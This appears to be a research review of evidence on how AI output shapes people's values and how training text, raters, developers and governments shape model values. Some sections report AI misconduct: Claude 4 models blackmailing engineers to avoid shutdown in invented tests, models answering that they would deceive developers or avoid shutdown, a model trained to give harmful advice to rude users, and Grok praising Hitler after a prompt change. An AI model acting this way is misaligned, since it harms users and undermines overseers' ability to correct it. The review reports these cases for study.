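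Right after the conversation, the immigration group showed less prejudice (d = 0.12) and more support for pro-immigration policies (d = 0.14). Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that 30–40% of the initial effects remained.

Attitudes changed most in conversations where the AI asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI then told the story of a particular immigrant. Exchanges of plain information did not predict a change. The researchers did not assign who heard a story, so more receptive people may just have had more of these conversations. Still, the pattern fits Paluck's suggestion that stories influence people more on topics outside their own lives.

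The table compares the studies that give an effect size both at the time and later.

| Study | People | Effect at first (d) | Effect later (d) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, judging by rules | 124 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 2 weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues, judging by consequences | 124 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 2 weeks |
| *Deep canvassing using AI* | 1,111 | 0.13 to 0.15 | About 0.04 to 0.06 | 5 weeks |
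| Velez and colleagues, social media test | 2,922 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 9 weeks |

The small study found by far the largest effects, surely in part because its participants worked through 20 dilemmas with a chatbot. But small studies also tend to overestimate effects, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance in them. The two bigger trials are probably a better guide to the effect of one ordinary conversation after a month or two.

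In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a single conversation with a chatbot that defied people's expectations of the other party had only a short-lived effect. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that chatbot conversations made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that a chatbot could make people more confident by agreeing with them. If the same is true of fiction, readers who ask a chatbot for stories that match their values may not hold those values more firmly afterward.

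### Why switching a feed on differs from switching it off

Algorithms also choose which human-written posts people see, and researchers can change that choice for months. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed people less from like-minded sources, found no effect on political attitudes either.

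Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some and on for others. In the first three rows of the table, positive numbers mean more conservative views.

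| Outcome (standard deviations) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All views on policies and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. A small sample cannot explain this difference, because about three times as many people started with the algorithm as without it.

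The difference probably comes from the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists and fewer by news organisations. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who were not switched. The chronological feed also shows posts from accounts a user follows, so users keep seeing those posts after the algorithm is turned off.

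Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were already different. They were older and better educated, and they used X more for news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but the researchers could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control. People who had to change feeds were also slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% against 20.9%), though the researchers' checks suggest this did not produce the result.

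Because of this asymmetry, if researchers take AI news summaries away from people who have read them for years and see no change, the summaries may still have affected those people earlier. A better test would give the summaries to people who have never used them, but such people are becoming harder to find.

### Changing what a feed favours

Researchers can change the order of an algorithm's posts instead of switching it off. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with a browser extension for 1,256 users of X. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and for a week the extension showed people either fewer or more of them.

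The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but those differences did not show up in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

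A longer experiment can test whether such effects build up. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feed algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One added news from reliable outlets, and another moved compassionate posts up and insults down. On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other party by 1.5 degrees.

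If the effect had grown steadily, six months should have produced a much larger effect than one week did. The comparison is rough, because the two teams changed different posts and measured slightly different things. Stray and colleagues could also alter feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. But the result fits the formula for repeated exposure, in which a steady supply of material holds opinion at a new level without pushing it further. The researchers were still altering the feeds when they gave the last survey, so the result does not show how much of the effect would have remained after they stopped.

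Most of these outcomes are feelings about parties or views on current issues. General trust in other people, which may go deeper, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale under the new algorithms, but this was one result among many and only just statistically significant. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X experiment works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. Values may take even longer to shift than political identities.

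*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that scores posts by which of Schwartz's values they express and lets users choose how much weight each value gets in their feed. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, users created feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from the usual ones. The experiments did not test whether such feeds change people's values. Researchers could test this by choosing the weights themselves, running the system for six months, and giving people Schwartz's questionnaire before and after.

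## How human writing and human raters shape the values in AI output

People also influence AI systems, and researchers can test this more cleanly than the effect of AI on people. They can train the same model twice on different text and compare the results, which is impossible with a person. The main obstacle is cost. Retraining a leading commercial model for an experiment would be far too expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models, or from larger ones that researchers gave a little extra training.

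Human values can enter a model through the texts developers collect, the balance of views in those texts, and the examples, ratings and written principles used in post-training.

### Novels as training data

Developers have trained language models on novels since the first version of GPT. Meta trained its LLaMA model on roughly 170,000 books, about a third of them fiction. To find out what fiction contributes, Roland and So (*Generative AI & Fictionality*, 2026) trained two versions of BERT, a small Google model from 2018 that learns by guessing hidden words. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of popular novels.

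On Wikipedia articles that neither version had seen, the version trained partly on novels correctly guessed 63% of the hidden words, compared with 65% for the Wikipedia version. But it was better at guessing a couple of dozen words, many of them about people and possibilities, such as "she", "you", "want" and "could". On unseen novels, it guessed 66% of the hidden words, and the Wikipedia version guessed 54%. When the researchers had both versions generate sentences, the Wikipedia version wrote about elections, pop charts and ice hockey. About half of the other version's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters thought or did.

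Fiction helped most with passages, usually at turning points in the plot, in which characters work out what others want, for instance from a clenched jaw. Roland and So conclude that novels mainly teach a model to invent plausible people. A model needs this skill to write stories that convey values, but the experiment did not measure which values the novels passed on. BERT cannot hold a conversation and had no post-training, so a modern chatbot may depend on novels quite differently.

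*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests newer models and comes closer to measuring values. The researchers gave Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open model, extra training on 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In one set, the helper's body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets and liked comforting people, although they never said so and gave good advice on both. After this training, the model was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task in ordinary chat.

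In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful character who began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When all the training stories were harmless, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

The models learned more from characters who resembled a chatbot, such as polite and helpful ones. A kind doctor in a novel might therefore influence a model more than the villain does. But an AI system wrote the stories for the experiment, and they have hardly any plot. In a real library, thousands of characters disagree with one another, so much of their influence may cancel out.

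### Stories about AI

Training data also includes a lot of writing about AI, from films about murderous computers to research on how AI systems might deceive people. A model trained on such text might learn to behave like the AI systems in it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

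The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most of the text about AI, around 9% of the data. For the other two, they added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well when the stakes were high. All four versions then answered 4,174 two-option questions in which one option was "misaligned", such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions.

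| Training text | Misaligned answers, situations in the added documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test, because the model could not copy its answer from an added document about the same situation. Good examples worked just as well there, but bad examples made no difference. Adding good examples also helped more than removing text about AI. One likely reason is that many of the good documents show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, which a model cannot learn from text that never mentions AI.

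Most of the benefit persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on good examples gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, and the version trained on ordinary text did so 34% of the time. The harm from bad examples did not persist in the main experiment, but it did in some versions where the researchers added the documents late in training. The good examples also lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four percentage points.

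Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does when it can act. The questions also concern how an AI should behave rather than how people should live. But the result shows that a small share of the training text can change what a model treats as the right choice, even after post-training.

### State media

A government can influence a model without intending to, because a state news agency gives its articles away and other sites copy them, while an independent newspaper may charge readers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for state media material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, by comparing it with newspaper articles that follow government scripts and articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

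They found extensive overlap in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the material.

Some developers try to remove state media from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers blocked web addresses linked to Russian state media and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They argue that text in other languages comes from places where people can express competing views. This is a reasonable defence, but it is still a value judgement about which political writing a model should learn from.

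Waight and colleagues tested whether state media changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. They trained separate versions on scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same subjects, and random Chinese web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no, and the version trained on random pages answered yes. But Llama 2's original training included little Chinese, so a few thousand articles may have affected it more than they would affect a commercial model.

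Nobody outside the companies can repeat this test on ChatGPT or Claude, so the researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on other questions. The gap was larger for bigger models. When a language model judged the answers instead, it chose the answer to the Chinese version 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

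The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English where the press was less free. This correlation could have causes other than state media. People in such countries may praise their government sincerely or avoid criticising it out of caution, and a model would learn from their writing too. The training test makes the state-media explanation more plausible, but does not show how much state media contributes to the gap in commercial models.

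### The political balance of ordinary text

Most training text is not political, and the political part leans left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from open datasets and used two language models to classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | What developers used it for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
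|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Main training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| RefinedWeb | Main training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Main training of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | Example answers for OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Dolci DPO | Preferred and rejected answers for OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The post-training data contains less political content than the web text, but that content is more one-sided. When the researchers checked the classifier, it missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning content may be higher.

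Ceron and colleagues then compared each dataset's stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the answers of the model trained on it. The average correlation was 0.88, but each correlation rests on only eight points. The main training datasets also resemble one another so closely (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on. The evidence that models copy the politics of their data is therefore weaker than the 0.88 correlation suggests, and the researchers say that the result does not establish cause. Experiments that change the data provide stronger evidence.

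### Example answers

In the first stage of post-training, the model usually learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that this stage sets most of a model's political stances, often very early. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one of two popular sets of examples and, at regular intervals, asked them 550 questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration.

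One set was WildChat, the public collection of chats in which Gupta and colleagues found many requests for fiction. After training on it, a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After training on the other set, Alpaca, the neutral share hardly changed, and support for immigration rose by 15 points. People wrote the questions in WildChat, but OpenAI's chatbots wrote the answers, and they tended to avoid taking sides. The Llama model's neutrality therefore came partly from OpenAI's decisions about its own models.

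How the mix of opinions affects the result is the subject of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually give different answers. They varied the share of examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100%, and scored each model by

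$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. If 70% of the examples are Democratic and the model's agreement with Democrats is 0.85, training has amplified the imbalance.

On questions that the training covered, every model amplified the imbalance in the training examples, so a modest majority could leave a minority with very little influence on the model. The effect shrank when the model reasoned before answering. The models also moved toward the majority group on questions that the training did not cover, but less, which is some evidence that they had learned a general political leaning as well as particular answers.

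### Human ratings

Ratings are the best-known way for people to shape a model. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model without moving too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result as

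$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $r$ is the reward score, $\beta$ sets how much the scores count, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The old probability stays in the formula, so ratings adjust rather than replace what the model learned from its training text. If "freedom" starts out ten times as likely as "love", the reward for "love" must be higher by $2.3/\beta$ to make the two equally likely.

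The training text also affects $r$, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every possible one-word answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to agency words such as "freedom" and "success", while models built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to communion words such as "love" and "friends". The difference appeared even when the same developer had used the same ratings for both.

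More ratings reduce the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. When the researchers trained their own reward models, the gap largely closed after about 100,000 comparisons. But it was still large in another team's pair of models after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's method preserved more of the original model.

Ratings may also change values less than expected because the two answers a rater compares often express similar values. A rater who prefers the clearer of two neutral answers on immigration doesn't teach the model a stance on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard rating data usually moved stances little for this reason, but two of the three training methods they compared raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 percentage points.

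It is also unclear how well ratings represent what people value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an answer on the spot. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. However, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that when 550 people were asked which action was preferable in various situations, their tendencies were similar across all recorded demographic groups. Who does the rating may matter less for everyday conduct than for contested moral and political questions.

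Developers also need to decide what role raters should play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three: standing in for the designers, providing evidence about a question, or having the authority to decide it as members of the public. If a company rejects raters who disagree with its own sample answers, it is using them to copy its judgement, and their ratings are poor evidence of what the public wants.

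### Goals in writing

Companies also train models on descriptions of the character they want, such as the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this approach at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. They suspect that Claude treated these scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters do in science fiction. When they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

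Training Claude on examples of good conduct worked better when the examples included reasons. About 10,000 examples in which Claude did not take the unethical option reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed Claude's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

This method gives the people who write one document, the constitution, a lot of influence, but the model writes most of the training text. For one dataset, Claude drafted the questions, answered them and then rewrote the answers to fit the constitution better. Without the rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The resulting values therefore depend on how Claude interprets the constitution as well as on what its writers meant.

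### Comparing models with populations

Wherever a model's values come from, researchers can ask whose they resemble. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues turned Pew Research Center polls into OpinionQA, a set of questions for comparing models' answers with those of different groups of Americans. Liu and colleagues used OpinionQA for their training experiments.

Researchers mostly use the World Values Survey to compare countries. The survey has more than 1,000 respondents in each country and translations into more than 50 languages, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) puts 101 of the survey's questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for 13 combinations of country and language. It tests whether naming a country in the prompt moves a model's answers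 closer to those of the people who live there.

A fair comparison has to cover the full range of answers. If 60% of a country's people say religion is very important to them and 40% say it is not, a model that always gives the majority answer leaves out the other 40%.

Models tend to lean left on policy questions. Ceron and colleagues tested models on 239 statements from European websites that help people decide how to vote. The models' answers mostly favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, and mostly opposed restrictions on migration. The clearest exception was Pythia, the oldest model, whose answers slightly favoured such restrictions.

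The developer's location matters too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' judgments of political figures differed by the developer's region and by the language of the question. The causes are hard to separate because a company's location affects its training text, the languages it supports and the rules it applies. Languages also don't have fixed political positions. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that answers in two languages could be far apart on one topic and close together, or even reversed, on another.

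### Whether questionnaires predict stories

Critics object that such answers may be weak evidence of a model's values because they change with the wording. Christian and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell whose title describes apparent cultural alignment as "Randomness, not representation". The choice of question also matters. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) bases its comparison on one World Values Survey item, chosen over others partly because models might refuse to answer those.

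Researchers can deal with some of this by repeating each question in different wordings. Ceron and colleagues used 72 versions of each statement and collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement. A stance that stays consistent across the versions is unlikely to be an accident of wording.

Some models' positions are also harder to change than others'. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, an attempt to override the model's preference while it was answering changed 58% of the answers from models that had stayed neutral throughout training, but only 2% from models trained toward Republican views at both stages. A model's average position may therefore not show how easily a user could change its answers.

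A model may also express one set of values in a questionnaire and another in a story, a problem that repetition doesn't solve. The stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected from gpt-4o-mini mostly celebrate tradition and small-town life, whereas someone who read only the policy answers that Ceron and colleagues collected might expect AI fiction to celebrate change. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two studies tested different models and a person can support both immigration and village festivals.

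Researchers could test whether a model's questionnaire answers predict the values in its fiction by giving about 20 models Schwartz's questionnaire and asking each for several hundred stories. If the models that rate tradition highest also write the most traditional plots, questionnaires are a useful shortcut. Otherwise, only audits of the stories can reliably show which values readers will encounter.

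### Which humans steer AI

Human values steer AI in the sense that changing what people write, or which writing developers use, changes the values a model expresses. The training experiments show this for small and medium-sized models, and the comparison of Chinese and English answers suggests that it also holds for commercial ones. However, the values a model expresses are not an average of humanity's values.

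Training counts documents rather than people, so a government script that hundreds of newspapers reprint may count hundreds of times unless the developer removes the copies. Someone who reads a lot but never posts anything is not counted at all. People who write in a language with little text online have almost no influence on a model's answers in English, but a single institution that publishes a lot in that language could have a large influence on the model's answers in that language.

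Developers have the most control, because a little well-chosen text can outweigh much more ordinary writing, as the documents about well-behaved AI did in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Raters seem to influence values less than the phrase "human feedback" suggests, at least when the answers they compare express similar views.

Some of the influence also comes from people who had no part in making the model. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model on a larger one's output, it picked up the larger model's political preferences, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A company that trains its model on a competitor's output may therefore give it some of the competitor's values without knowing it.

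## Companies, governments and users who steer AI output on purpose

The state news agencies in Waight and colleagues' study influenced AI models without necessarily trying to, but other people and institutions do try. Developers can change a model's training, the company running a service can change the model's hidden instructions, a government can set conditions for selling a model, and a user can ask for a particular kind of story. The evidence on these attempts comes mostly from published rules and tests of how models answered afterwards.

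### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI publishes a long description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. The company announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority that determines who can change it, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm. They can override the default of objectivity, but only by asking explicitly. The model can adapt its tone and style to hints, so it may infer from someone's past chats that they like short answers, but it should not infer that they want a conservative account of a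 strike. The October update keeps this default, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for Claude, a document of about 20,000 words that the company uses in two stages of training (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, *Claude's Constitution, with Amanda Askell*, 2026). The table compares the two documents on the points that matter most for readers' values. The OpenAI column is based on the 2025 *Model Spec*, which predates the reorganisation by a year.

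| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Contested moral and political questions | Give context and the strongest arguments for each position, without taking a stance | Give balanced information in neutral terms, and generally do not volunteer an opinion |
| Exceptions | Say clearly that violations such as slavery and genocide are wrong | Do not invent balance where the evidence is clear |
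| Fiction | Help without imposing an objective point of view | Weigh the value of creative work against possible harm, and do not refuse fiction out of excess caution |
| Influence on users | Never pursue an agenda of the model's own, even by leaving out facts or viewpoints | Do not influence people in ways that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing |

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to behave in much the same way on politics, but they describe that behavior differently. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as a description of good character. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's October update widened this gap by removing whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. OpenAI classed the change as deleting style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

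Both companies still have to decide which questions count as open. OpenAI treats the legality of euthanasia as open and the legality of slavery as settled, and few people would object to either choice. But whether daughters should inherit as much as sons is politically contested in some countries, while others treat equal inheritance as a basic right. On that question, a model would favour somebody's values whether it presented both sides or picked one.

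OpenAI has also changed its position on influence. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its defaults. In a later version, OpenAI said that refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Under the October 2026 text, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its own guess about what they would decide as their decision. This aim is sensible but hard to check from outside, because the same sentences can help a person reflect or nudge them toward an answer.

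Fiction is the largest gap in both documents' treatment of values. A model that gives a balanced answer about immigration can still write fifty stories in which the heroine comes home to save the village festival. The rule on objectivity doesn't apply to those stories, and it would be odd to apply it, since a novel that treated every side equally would be a poor one. The default values in fiction are therefore mostly a by-product of training, while the companies write detailed rules for questions that make up a small share of what people ask.

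### How closely the models follow these texts

OpenAI has measured its models against the whole Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, scored each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe took the median score and counted 6 or 7 as compliance.

| Model | Responses that complied with the Spec |
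|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise from 72% is real, though part of it reflects changes in the Spec since GPT-4o's training. The order of the top models means little, because each score is based on 596 conversations and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and because GPT-5 Thinking, which came first, graded its own answers. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they gave every conversation equal weight, however common or important the situation. The test also used simple, everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, and it predates the October version. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

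OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT stays objective by default. It used 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative, and looked for five faults, such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or dismissing the user's view. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*, GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed any political bias.

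The second figure is low partly because most requests have nothing to do with politics. If 0.5% of responses are political, roughly the share about elections or voting that Velez and colleagues cite for Claude, then 0.01% of all responses could be as much as 2% of the political ones, which would still be low.

Anthropic tests even-handedness by making matching requests from opposite political positions and comparing the quality of help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about as well as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude was also the grader, so the company had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. As in the audit of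 news summaries, the fairness ratings depend on the grader.

All these tests come from the companies that made the models or from one of their competitors. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* divides the available evidence into observations of how models behave and information about how developers train them, and finds significant gaps in both. In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. Critics at Oxford think Anthropic avoids hard questions about loyalty, such as how Claude should help a researcher who is investigating Anthropic (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

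### Asking the public

Companies could reduce the influence of their own staff by letting the public choose some of the principles used to train a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The two organizations then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than the other model, but the two had similar political leanings.

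That last result fits the training studies, where text and example answers influenced political stances more than later feedback did. Another possible explanation is that the public and the company had asked for similar things on politics.

More than 1,000 people gave feedback on the Model Spec in an OpenAI pilot study. OpenAI acknowledges that its early studies did not represent a broad range of views, though they led to some changes. The company chooses which suggestions to accept and can revise the rules at any time. It did so twice in about ten weeks in 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update on teenagers and false premises, and the five values followed in October. By comparison, China's government needed six years to bring its new politics textbooks into nearly every province.

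### An owner who changes the instructions

The best-documented case of an owner adjusting a model's politics in public is that of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and started publishing those instructions.

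In early July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted that instruction and apologised, but attributed the episode mainly to a separate update that had been live for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions to reply like a human and match the tone of the post being answered, which led Grok to match the tone of extremists. By xAI's account, the antisemitism was an unintended result of instructions about style.

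The intended changes worked better, though not precisely. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July its answers had moved right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy. They had moved left on about a third, mostly questions about social issues. After Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok named low birth rates instead.

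None of this required retraining. A few sentences in a prompt can change the answers that millions of people get by the next morning. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* traced another such change, a pro-life slant, to a single guideline. Because prompts can be changed quickly, mistakes are also easy to reverse, and outsiders can explain them more easily if the prompt is published. OpenAI has promised never to use such instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. The promise does not cover other companies that build on its models, and those companies may explicitly ask for a point of view.

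Grokipedia is a reference work shaped by one company's choices. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok accepts or rejects them, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers argue over changes in public. Errors and slants can still be corrected, but no other group of editors can insist on it. The slant that Koch and Posztos measured was still there in November 2026, so it does not look like a temporary problem from the launch. Grokipedia's text also reaches people who never visit the site. In January 2026, the Guardian found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited it nine times in answers to just over a dozen questions.

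### China's core socialist values

China's government regulates the values in AI text. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, equality, patriotism and the rule of law. The measures also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

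A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires developers to test their model on at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of its answers must be acceptable. Developers also need 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. Another 500 questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. To comply, a model therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics instead of always refusing to discuss it.

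In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused roughly a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to write less and make more errors. The gap was smaller when the questions were in English, but it remained, which suggests that developers' deliberate choices matter in addition to the censored Chinese text that all these models learn from.

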